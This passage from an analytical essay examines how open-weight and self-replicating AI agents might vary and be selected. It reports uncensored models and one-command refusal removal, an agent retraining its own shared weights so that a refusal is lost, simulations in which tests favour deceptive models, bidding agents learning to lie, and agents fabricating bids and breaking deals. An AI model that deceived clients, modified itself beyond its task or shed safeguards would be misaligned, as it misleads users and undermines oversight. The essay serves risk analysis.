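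In the simple model, the number of real examples matters more than their share of the data. As long as real examples are a small minority, *m* of them per generation preserve a fraction 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the original diversity. One example preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, however much artificial data there is. Preserving a particular rare fact takes many more real examples. A fact that occurs once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a generation to which 10,000 of them are added.

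Hintze's child learned only from its parent, but an agent with internet access could collect real text for its offspring. However, an agent that can read its own weight file has little reason to teach, because copying the file takes far fewer resources and loses nothing. The large amount of resources that teaching requires is therefore a weak reason to doubt that open-weight agents could spread.

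### How faithful copying can halt evolution

The 12 frozen populations fit a pattern that biologists had already found in Avida. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first found that a rate of roughly 4.6 mutations per program per generation led to the highest fitness after about 15,000 generations. They then let the rate itself evolve, and it settled far below that level, even in populations that started above it.

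Clune and colleagues showed why by putting programs that mutated at the best long-term rate in direct contests with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations put a lineage at a disadvantage in every generation, while a useful mutation may take so long to appear that the lineage dies out first.

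Organisms never stop mutating, because accurate copying uses resources and genetic drift limits how accurate selection can make it. Self-copying models have no such lower limit on mutation, so Hintze concludes that their evolution may limit itself, and says large, capable models "are not on this path". Hintze is more concerned about tiny models, because an experimenter could evolve one with few resources to exploit a particular security weakness.

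This conclusion is well supported for tiny models with mutating weights and for teaching on a small budget. It does not cover copying plus fine-tuning, which is closest to what people do with open-weight models.

### Copying plus fine-tuning

In Hintze's proposal, a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on a set of training examples. The copy also inherits the examples, and can change them before it makes copies of its own. It gets its parent's abilities from the weights, so it doesn't need to learn them again. Fine-tuning then adds differences, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train a new model.

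Fine-tuning might avoid both meltdown and freezing. It usually does less damage than random changes to the weights, and an agent can discard a bad result and try again from the same file. But selection could favour agents that skipped fine-tuning if it usually made copies worse, or if it used more resources than it gained.

Hintze calls this mode "Lamarckian self-modification", after the discredited theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and does not count it as Darwinian evolution. This classification does not affect premise 3, because Lewontin's conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance.

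The closest experiment is one by Gilestro. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each stored what it learned in an adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged base model. In each of six generations, a child inherited its parent's adapter and trained it on a new skill, using 300 new examples and 150 old ones to prevent forgetting. The lineages finished with an average accuracy of about 80% across all six skills. Accuracy on the first skill rose from 85% to 88%.

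Repeated fine-tuning can therefore pass on abilities and add to them, at least for six generations with reminders of earlier skills. Gilestro also tried selection, replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after every generation, but this raised final accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.4%. Every lineage was scheduled to learn the same six skills, so selection had few lasting differences to act on. The small gain is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if thousands of owners trained their agents on different things.

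Other researchers have selected among larger groups of models. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) evolved populations of up to 40 models. *PopuLoRA* (2026) recombines and randomly alters adapters, but new behaviour still comes from ordinary training afterwards. Hintze knows of no experiment in which models inherit, alter and compete on their own sets of training examples.

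### Would defenders defeat a lineage that had stopped varying?

In a lineage of exact copies, every copy has the same weaknesses. A hosting firm that learned to recognise one copy could look for the same signs in the others. A rival lineage that still varied might include some copies that escaped detection, and those could take over. This is an inference, because no experiment has tested it with language models and defenders who adapt.

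A second set of contests by Clune and colleagues supports the idea. They used a simpler environment in which both lineages began poorly adapted and a useful combination of mutations was within reach. The mutating lineage also had a much lower mutation rate than in the earlier contests, so harmful mutations did it less damage. It won 238 of 250 contests, and the lineage that never mutated won 2. A mutating lineage can therefore win if harmful mutations do little enough damage and useful ones arrive soon enough.

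Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, modelled how small populations decline toward extinction, either because they accumulate harmful mutations or because they produce too few useful ones. In a changing environment, the shortage of useful mutations was usually the greater danger. Exact copying prevents useful mutations as well as harmful ones.

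Which lineage does better could depend on when defenders change their methods. Suppose harmful changes eliminate 10% of the varying lineage's offspring in each generation, and the two lineages are otherwise equal. The ratio of exact copies to varying ones then grows about eightfold in 20 generations and nearly 38,000-fold in 100. If defenders change their methods after 20 generations, many varying copies remain to exploit the change. After 100 generations there may be none if the total population has stopped growing. While both lineages are still growing, the varying one can become a tiny minority without dying out.

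Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that a population with frozen weights will stay helpless. An agent with fixed weights can still change its tactics, as the worm did, and the notes it leaves for later copies can vary. If even one owner fine-tunes a copy, new variants begin to appear again.

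## Fine-tuned descendants of open-weight models, and who selects them

Many people already fine-tune open-weight models, and many of them publish the results on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, where others can change them again. The published models vary, inherit traits from the models they were made from, and are copied at very unequal rates, although people do the copying.

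### Family trees on Hugging Face

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload an altered model can tag it with the model they started from and how they changed it. The researchers followed these tags from child to parent to reconstruct family trees. The trees include fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models (which combine two or more parents) and quantized models (whose weights have been rounded to save memory).

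One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 quantized, and only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Quantized models and adapters are generally much less likely to have offspring, so Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance only in fine-tuned models. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations long. The trees leave out any model whose uploader didn't tag its parent.

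To measure inheritance, the researchers compared the models' labels, such as those for licence, supported languages and task. Models from the same family had much more similar labels than models picked at random. Surprisingly, siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were on average more alike than a parent and its child.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose each child has a chance *u* of differing from its parent in some label. A parent and child then match with probability 1 − *u*. Two siblings match if neither has changed, or if both have changed in the same way, so if they change independently, their chance of matching is at most

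(1 − *u*)² + *u*².

If each child changes a label independently with probability *u*, siblings can match more often than parent and child only if *u* is more than one half. But only about 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, so licences would match at most 74.5% of the time between siblings and 85% between parent and child. The similarity between siblings must therefore come from other labels that most children change, or from families in which nearly all the children change in the same way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations are fast and go in consistent directions. Shared software may be part of the reason, because the documentation for about 30% of the derived models mentions automatic generation.

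### Which traits drift, and why drift is not selection

Licences tend to become more permissive as models are modified and passed on. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, bans some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on an altered model to include the same terms. Gemma descendants that have a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such rules. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Careless labelling could also explain the records. In either case, the labels of these later copies no longer include a restriction that the original developer wanted.

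Three other traits also drift:

- **Languages:** the original models often support many languages, but their descendants tend to list only one or a few, usually including English.
- **Tasks:** 23% of children have a different task from their parent. Nearly all of these changes fit a single order, which runs roughly from processing raw text or speech, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning.
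- **Documentation:** a child's description is on average about half as long as its parent's.

None of this shows that English-only models or models with permissive licences have more descendants. The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary biology, separates the two ways in which the average of a trait *z* can change between generations:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *w* is the number of offspring a model has, *w̄* is the average number, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a model's offspring and the model itself. The first term is selection, which is positive if models with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term is change during copying. If everyone who fine-tuned a model made it English-only, the population would shift towards English even if every model had the same number of offspring.

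Laufer and colleagues counted differences between parents and children, which belong to the second term. Their study is therefore good evidence for inheritance and for variation with a direction, but not for selection. It also covers labels rather than behaviour, so a model could keep every label its parent had and still lose its safety training.

Whatever selection does occur on Hugging Face is human-directed, because people choose which models to download, alter and publish.

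### Models without refusals

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help writing malware. Other people remove this trait on purpose. Some fine-tune a model on examples that contain no refusals. Others use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed or weakened their refusals. It also found 8,164 repackaged versions, about 2.4 per original, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because they count web pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and because a language model did the sorting without human checks.

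At least 1,055 people or groups made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Other people do most of the repackaging, and three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions. One of these accounts takes public requests and runs a partly automated process. Companies commission models too. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French company Mistral, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

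Removing a model's refusals became much easier in late 2025, when a programmer released Heretic, a tool that does it with a single command. The number of new original versions without refusals rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before its release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. By November 2026, almost every popular model had such a version. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covers ten open-weight models. Other people had already published such versions of nine of them, and the paper's author then published versions of the tenth.

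People also download these models, though it is hard to tell how many use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the list includes old models such as GPT-J-6B, which was never trained to refuse requests, and a few popular models can greatly raise an average. Uncensored models made up less than 2% of the language models, so they had not displaced the others.

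Neither count can show whether removing refusals gives a model a selection advantage, because neither compares uncensored models with other fine-tuned versions of the same parents. 10a Labs' figures do show that people repackage some uncensored models much more often than others. Other people made about 1,800 repackaged versions of 192 originals by one maker, huihui-ai, an average of about 9.4 per original. The average for the remaining originals was about 1.9.

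Ease of use seems to explain much of the difference in how widely people adopt these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared, as Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, matured. The Dolphin family of models powers 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama users can install it with one command. Some of that advantage comes from Dolphin's listing in Ollama's catalogue, so a descendant that was not listed there would not inherit it.

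People can therefore produce and spread variants without a safety trait within months, even though the original developers object. This seriously weakens the domestication argument for anyone who expects "human-directed" to mean "safe". However, it is not evidence of feral agents, because people removed the models' refusals, chose where the models went and started the copies. If people stopped copying the models, their numbers would stop growing.

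The missing trait also differs from the traits in premise 5. A model that answers every request need not gather resources or resist removal. 10a Labs points out that uncensored models are hard to remove, but that is because different people keep copies in different places. When Hugging Face no longer hosted one of the three largest repackaging accounts, copies of that account's models remained elsewhere. A harmless model that people copied as widely would be equally hard to remove.

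Removing refusals could still help a lineage that had begun to copy itself, because Qwen3.5-122B often refused to replicate in Palisade's tests. In that case, people would have introduced the useful mutation before any undirected selection began.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In all these cases, a person decided to change the weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from Irregular, another AI security company, describes experiments in which an agent made that decision. Irregular used one open-weight model to power both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The two ran as separate instances but loaded their weights from the same file.

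The application used a model to translate ordinary English into kelp, a query language the model could not have learned beforehand because Irregular had invented it. The application got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training, changing weights or installing a new model, but the agent had access to the application's code, testing and training tools, the weight file and the system that put new versions into service.

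The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and installed the result. Because the two instances shared a file, this also replaced the model that would power the agent's own future instances. Irregular found that several conditions affected whether agents did this:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| A more capable model | More likely to choose to change the weights |
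| Access to the weights and training tools | More likely to propose fine-tuning |
| A clear way to fix the application's code | Less likely to propose fine-tuning |
| No hint of training in the task or the code | Capable models still proposed fine-tuning |

Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. Irregular also gave the agents access to everything they needed and chose a fault in the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary companies.

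The retraining could change more than the model's knowledge of kelp. Irregular showed that a retrained model could memorise confidential data and repeat it later, even when it could no longer look the data up. The agent's retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Every service and coding agent that used the shared file then inherited both changes. An owner who tested only the kelp translations would have missed them.

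Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also changed themselves, but Zhang and colleagues had built the experiment for that purpose and left the weights alone. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that edit their weights, again by design. Between periods of work, each agent receives its weights and a record of its work, and can run a limited number of practice tasks before deciding whether to make an edit. Later work starts from the edited weights, so edits can accumulate. Irregular's agent had not been assigned to change itself, and treated retraining as one more way to repair software.

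This means that a population of open-weight agents might not need people to supply new variants. A lineage of exact copies could begin to vary again when one member tried to fix a fault. The changes would probably tend to be useful, since an agent that retrains a model is trying to improve something and can test the result. This brings agents closer to copying plus fine-tuning, the mode that Hintze proposed but did not test. Irregular's experiment lacked two parts of that mode, because the agent replaced a model without increasing the number of copies, and different versions did not compete.

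In this case, people set the goal and gave the agent its access, but the agent chose the method, the training data and when to install the new model. The owner could still restore the old file after noticing a problem. Irregular recommends that owners decide in advance whether an agent may change the model at all, and require an evaluation and approval before a changed model goes into service. Agents would still produce the variants, but people would again select which ones to use, and how well they selected would depend on the quality of their tests.

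### When tests select models that only appear aligned

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when people repeatedly choose models by testing their alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what the testers want. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has a number *v* (its value) for how much good or harm it does in the world, and a number *a* (its signal) for how good it looks in a test. A belief is deceptive if it does harm (negative *v*) but looks good (positive *a*).

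Each generation takes three steps:

1. A test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score *F* is the average of their signals, weighted by how strongly the questions activate them.
2. The program picks parents at random, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(*βF*), where *β* sets the strength of selection.
3. Children inherit all their parent's beliefs. In versions with mutation, some beliefs are then swapped for others from a common pool.

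If one model scores 0.1 more than another, it is about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent when *β* is 1 and 4.5 times as likely when *β* is 15. These are selection advantages of about 0.1 and 3.5 in the terms used for agents. The true value *v* matters to reproduction only as far as it correlates with the signal.

That correlation, *ρ*, determines how many beliefs are deceptive at the start. In the simplest version, the expected share is

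¼ − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π),

which is 25% if the test reveals nothing about true value, 10% if *ρ* is 0.8 and zero if the test is perfect. If selection did nothing except remove every belief with a negative signal, these shares would double, because half of all beliefs have a positive signal at the start and all the deceptive ones are in that half.

In the simulation, 35% of beliefs were deceptive at the end when *ρ* was zero, and none were when the test was perfect. The average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of *ρ*, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told a harmless population from one in which a third of the beliefs were deceptive.

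Eicher then divided the beliefs into three groups. Benign and deceptive beliefs both had an average signal of 0.7, while neutral beliefs averaged 0.2. The test therefore favoured benign and deceptive beliefs over neutral ones but could not tell them from each other. So a test can spread deception even if deceptive models score no higher than good ones, as long as models that look good score higher than models that look unimpressive.

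When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because some beliefs from the neutral group also do harm while looking good, and these count towards the 32% but not the 10%.

Without mutation, stronger selection made little difference, because models could only pass on beliefs already in the population. Under strong selection (*β* = 15), the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But strong selection did not make the models better for the world, since in populations with mutation, average true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

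Eicher also tried to improve the tests. Gradually raising the correlation between signal and value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced average true value when used on its own. Combining both measures with mutation gave the best results: the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and true value rose, with no significant loss in test scores. Eicher didn't test these three parts in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all of them are necessary.

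Unlike Ofria's programs, the simulated beliefs do not respond to being tested, and a real model's behaviour does not divide neatly into separate beliefs with fixed values. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. But the simulation does show that selection directed entirely by humans can still favour something the testers would reject.

It also assumes that all testers want the same thing, which is untrue of people testing open-weight models. A developer may discard a version that refuses too few dangerous requests, while the maker of an uncensored model discards one that refuses too many. Venice.ai reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for the model it commissioned, and its customers see the low rate as an advantage. A more accurate test of refusals would help both kinds of developer select the models they want.

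## Agents that survive by earning money

If agents have to pay for their own computing, those that earn enough keep running and the rest stop, so nobody has to test them. Hendrycks's argument about competition among firms suggests that this kind of selection is unsafe, even though customers have little reason to pay for bad work. Researchers have since tried selection by income in simulations, and a group of programmers tried it with real money.

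### Two markets for arithmetic

The cleanest experiment is an October 2026 market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, in which twenty agents multiplied five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The amount it had to pay depended on the market's rules, and the researchers ran ten populations under each set of rules.

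| Rules | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with living descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market: a fine of 500 for each wrong answer | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Token market: a charge of 1 for each token written | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No market: two agents removed at random each round | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

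An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and its replacement received a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random.

At these prices, agents in the accuracy market had to get 80% of their answers right to break even. An agent with the initial average accuracy of 37% would lose about 215 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. In the token market, agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average was still 160 in the last round, so the population was losing money and had probably not finished adapting.

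Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where no rule penalised mistakes. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Language models do better at long calculations when they write out the steps, but each step uses tokens, so agents that wrote less were cheaper to run and made more mistakes.

Accuracy and token use are what biologists call correlated traits. They change together because they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between them was 0.82. It was nearly as high (0.78) in the populations without a market, so selection did not create it.

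The Price equation shows how a charge on tokens lowers accuracy. Its selection term for accuracy *A* is Cov(*w*, *A*)/*w̄*, where *w* is an agent's number of offspring. Suppose *w* falls steadily as the agent uses more tokens *T*, so that *w* = *a* − *bT*. Then

Cov(*w*, *A*) = −*b* Cov(*T*, *A*).

This is negative whenever agents that write more are also more accurate. Accuracy falls faster when the price of tokens is higher (a larger *b*).

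The fall to 10% in the token market is more convincing if rewording alone tended to make prompts more elaborate, because selection then had to overcome that tendency. The evidence that token use rose in the accuracy market is weaker, because the final figure of 443 did not differ significantly from the 383 without a market.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. This never happened without a market, although about two agents were replaced per round in both cases. The largest family made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% without a market. To get from one agent in twenty to 93% in 25 rounds, a family must grow about 25% faster per round than all the others combined. To reach 32% by luck, without selection, the largest family had to grow only about 9% faster per round.

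Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation they already knew about. Other correlations may be harder to foresee. For example, an agent that asks its owner before spending money probably works more slowly than one that doesn't. If customers paid for speed, selection could remove the habit of asking even though no customer objected to it.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which provides computing for blockchain applications, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the agents' social media posts and financial transactions and interviewed two of the developers.

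Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly because it is popular. Money from the coin was supposed to pay for the agent's computing. An agent could reproduce if the total value of its coins reached $500,000. If the coins didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to shut itself down.

All the agents used the same language model. Each child inherited a file of settings from its parent, and the design called for random changes to settings such as how often to post, how to phrase prompts and how much money to keep available for trading. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, for a total of 13 births.

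The project's main rule was that only AIs could create AIs, but people were involved at every stage. Traders decided which coins rose in value. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), the rules also let holders of a parent's coin vote on the traits of its children. The developers kept a switch that could stop any agent. The social network X, where the agents advertised themselves, limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend accounts.

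People also did most of the adapting. Automated traders known as snipers watched the accounts that paid for new coins and immediately bought up the first supply, which left little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong report that sniping wiped out one generation. The developers then had a parent prepare seven launches and keep the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary users complained that this looked like a planned scam. The next version launched coins in stages, dropped any with suspicious early purchases and announced a coin only when the buying looked natural.

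Hu and Rong compare this arms race to the one between hosts and parasites in Tierra. But Tierra's programs became resistant through mutation and selection, whereas programmers wrote Spore.fun's defences. This redesign shows how quickly people can help a lineage they want to keep.

The agents themselves tried to survive largely by issuing coins and seeking attention. Between January and April 2025, the original agent published 946 posts and 16,268 replies. Its memory of these exchanges influenced what it wrote next, and hostile users exploited this by repeating an insult until the agent began to use it.

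Adam and Eve had identical code, but when a developer suggested letting the public help design their children, Adam wanted no human involvement and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different experiences, but chance could also explain it, because language models' output is partly random. Tong then turned the disagreement into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch coins without protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept proposals from people and set aside fixed shares of their money.

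By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its coins were worth $1.1 million in total, and it held about $114,000. Hu and Rong say that "external pressures" stopped the population from growing, but they do not explain why each agent stopped running.

They also don't compare the agents' inherited settings with their success. Spore.fun shows that agents can pay for and start modified copies of themselves in a real market, at least with developers repairing the process, but not that selection changed any trait. Adam's and Eve's coins attracted speculators almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent had done much to earn the money. If a child does well because its parent is famous or the market is booming, its success is weak evidence that its settings are good.

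### What income rewards

In both cases, copies depended on income, but the sources of income differed. The accuracy market checked every answer, whereas the token market paid for unchecked answers. Buyers of Spore.fun's coins mostly weren't paying for work, since a buyer can profit by reselling a coin to someone willing to pay more.

Selection by income favours good work only if bad work costs an agent more than it saves. The final averages from the two arithmetic markets give a rough idea of how much checking this takes. Suppose a careful agent uses 443 tokens per answer and is right 94% of the time, while a terse one uses 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. Each pays 1 unit per token and 500 for every wrong answer that the market notices. If the market notices a fraction *q* of wrong answers, the careful agent does better when

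500 × 0.84 × *q* > 283,

because it makes mistakes on 84 percentage points fewer answers but uses 283 more tokens. The market would have to notice more than 67% of the mistakes. (Both agents would lose money at these prices, but the careful one would lose it more slowly.) If tokens cost a tenth as much, noticing 7% would be enough. Cheaper computing can therefore favour honest work, as long as somebody does some checking.

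This calculation assumes that agents can't affect what customers notice. An agent that can talk to its customers may find it cheaper to mislead them than to do the work.

### Agents that bid for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn to mislead clients when they compete for contracts. Each of its 50 scenarios contained a client's request and private descriptions of what two bidders could really do. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' public statements alone. A second copy of GPT-4o read both the statements and the private descriptions and counted false claims.

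After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table gives the results for agents whose instructions neither allowed nor encouraged deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |
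| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |

All six models won far more contracts, although their real abilities had not changed. They also made false claims in more of their turns. But even the most honest model had made a false claim in 84% of its first sessions, so the main change was that more of each bid was false.

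More lying does not by itself explain the extra wins. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, before any rewriting, the models made false claims more often but won hardly any more contracts. The rewritten instructions may also have made the bids more persuasive in honest ways.

Other agents were told to reflect on how to win honestly. With this guidance, Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from it, compared with just under four from agents without the guidance. Gemini's wins therefore don't clearly contradict the study's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well truly honest bidders would do.

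Deceptive strategies carried over to new contracts better than honest ones. In nine scenarios they had not seen, Gemini and Qwen won every time after guidance to deceive. Qwen won 67% of the time after guidance to be honest. Agents that had not rewritten their instructions won between 11% and 22% of the time.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent left more copies than another. The experiment shows learning, and is evidence about what selection would favour in such a market if owners copied the winners.

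Lying was also unusually safe in this market because the client never saw the finished work and so could not demand a refund, warn others or choose someone else next time. In the calculation above, this means *q* was zero. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out long-term reputation.

### Sales pitches and vending machines

Pressure to sell can also alter a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between pairs of these texts, and they fine-tuned the models on the winners. Owners of open-weight models could easily do the same, using real sales figures to pick the winners, and every later copy would inherit the changes.

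After training, harmful or populist content was more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. About a quarter of the election messages were already populist before training, but the other kinds of content started below 8%. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6% under the training method that also used the audience's comments. Real people preferred the pitches of the model trained this way to those of the original in 56% of 925 comparisons. False information in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but it became less common in Llama's posts.

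Misrepresenting a product did not always help sell it. One version of Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often after training, but its win rate against the original model rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. The false claims may have come with other changes in the writing, much as inaccuracy came with brevity in the token market.

More capable agents have more ways to raise their income. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test made by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182. Claude invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models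 collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

Nobody selected these agents for their profits, and the final balance is not enough to tell how much of the money came from misconduct. An owner who copies whichever agent earns most could not tell from the balance either. Good stock management and unpaid refunds both raise it, so the owner would copy both.

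### Saving and reproducing

Premise 5 implies that selection will favour agents that gather resources, but not necessarily agents that hoard money. Hoarding may help an agent survive a bad month, but it also means the agent has fewer offspring in a good one.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates this trade-off. The servers distribute free videos, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and rent further servers for their offspring. They run ordinary software rather than language models. Each server inherits its parent's level of caution, a number *c*, with a small random change. It reproduces only if it can still pay its own rent for 60(1 + *c*) days afterwards. The limits on *c* keep this period between 81 days for the least cautious servers and 114 days for the most cautious.

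In a run without income, the first server began with €10,000, enough to rent one server for about 3,060 days. Reproduction only divided this money among more servers. The population grew to 33 within 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153.

A second run lasted 510 days, with generous income that paused whenever the population reached 60. While money was coming in, the less cautious half of the servers reproduced about 50% faster. The cautious half also died slightly faster, at 0.88% of servers per day compared with 0.66%, although it should have survived the pauses better. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution.

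The make-up of the population does not fit this conclusion well. By day 450, the most cautious group had grown to 43% of the servers and the least cautious to 40%, while the group in between had shrunk. Even the least cautious servers kept almost three months' rent, so the simulation compared large reserves with larger ones. The simulation does not support the idea that selection favours hoarding, but it is only weak evidence against it. Reserves should matter more where income is scarce or stops for longer.

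### Earning a living on the real internet

Income is scarce for agents that have to find it themselves. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the internet in spring 2026 and told them, in effect, to earn the money they needed to keep running. None earned enough before a starting balance of $600 ran out, and the researchers then kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, one agent sold a collection of its essays for $5. That would rent a computer that can run Qwen3.6-27B for five hours at most, at the price Air and colleagues estimate.

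Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents were much better at solving problems that people gave them than at finding profitable ones. Many websites also require a phone number or a test meant to keep out automated users. Stronger models released since then may find more work, but an agent without a legal identity will still have trouble opening accounts and getting paid.

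These obstacles slow down honest agents more than dishonest ones. Guan and colleagues' worm needed no income because it ran on its victims' computers. None of the OpenLife agents tried to seize resources when their money ran out. But if some agents in a larger population did, and the others could not find paying customers, only the thieves would leave descendants.

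## How fast AI populations could adapt, and when helping people would pay

A trait that helps agents survive is a more urgent problem if it spreads in a week than if it takes decades. How long it takes depends on the selection advantage *s*, the generation time and how rare the trait is at first.

### How quickly a favoured variant spreads

If *p* is the share of the population that carries a favoured variant, the ratio of favoured to ordinary copies is *p*/(1 − *p*), the variant's odds. These odds grow by a factor of (1 + *s*)^*t* over *t* generations, whether the population is growing or shrinking, because anything that changes both kinds' offspring in the same proportion cancels out of the ratio. For the variant's share to rise from *p* to 1 − *p*, the odds must grow by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)², which takes

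*t* = 2 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / ln(1 + *s*)

generations. The table starts from one copy in 10,000 and ends when all but one in 10,000 carry the variant.

| | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generations needed | 193 | 27 |
| Time if a generation takes one hour | 8 days | 27 hours |
| Time if a generation takes four days | 2 years | 3.5 months |

One hour is roughly the pace of Palisade's chain of copies, and four days is in line with Zhou and Freeman's forecast for household devices.

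Much of this time passes before anyone is likely to notice the variant. With *s* = 0.1, it makes up only about 1% of the population after 48 generations and takes another 96 to reach 99%. A hosting firm that inspected 100 random copies after 24 generations would have only a 9% chance of finding it.

An observer can also use the rule to measure *s*. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* did this for two bacterial strains competing inside fly cells. It plotted the logarithm of the ratio between the strains against time and used the slope of the line as the estimate of *s*. If a variant's share of a population of agents rose from 1% to 2% in seven generations, *s* would be about 0.1. A steady rise over many generations would be much better evidence of selection than one jump, which could be luck.

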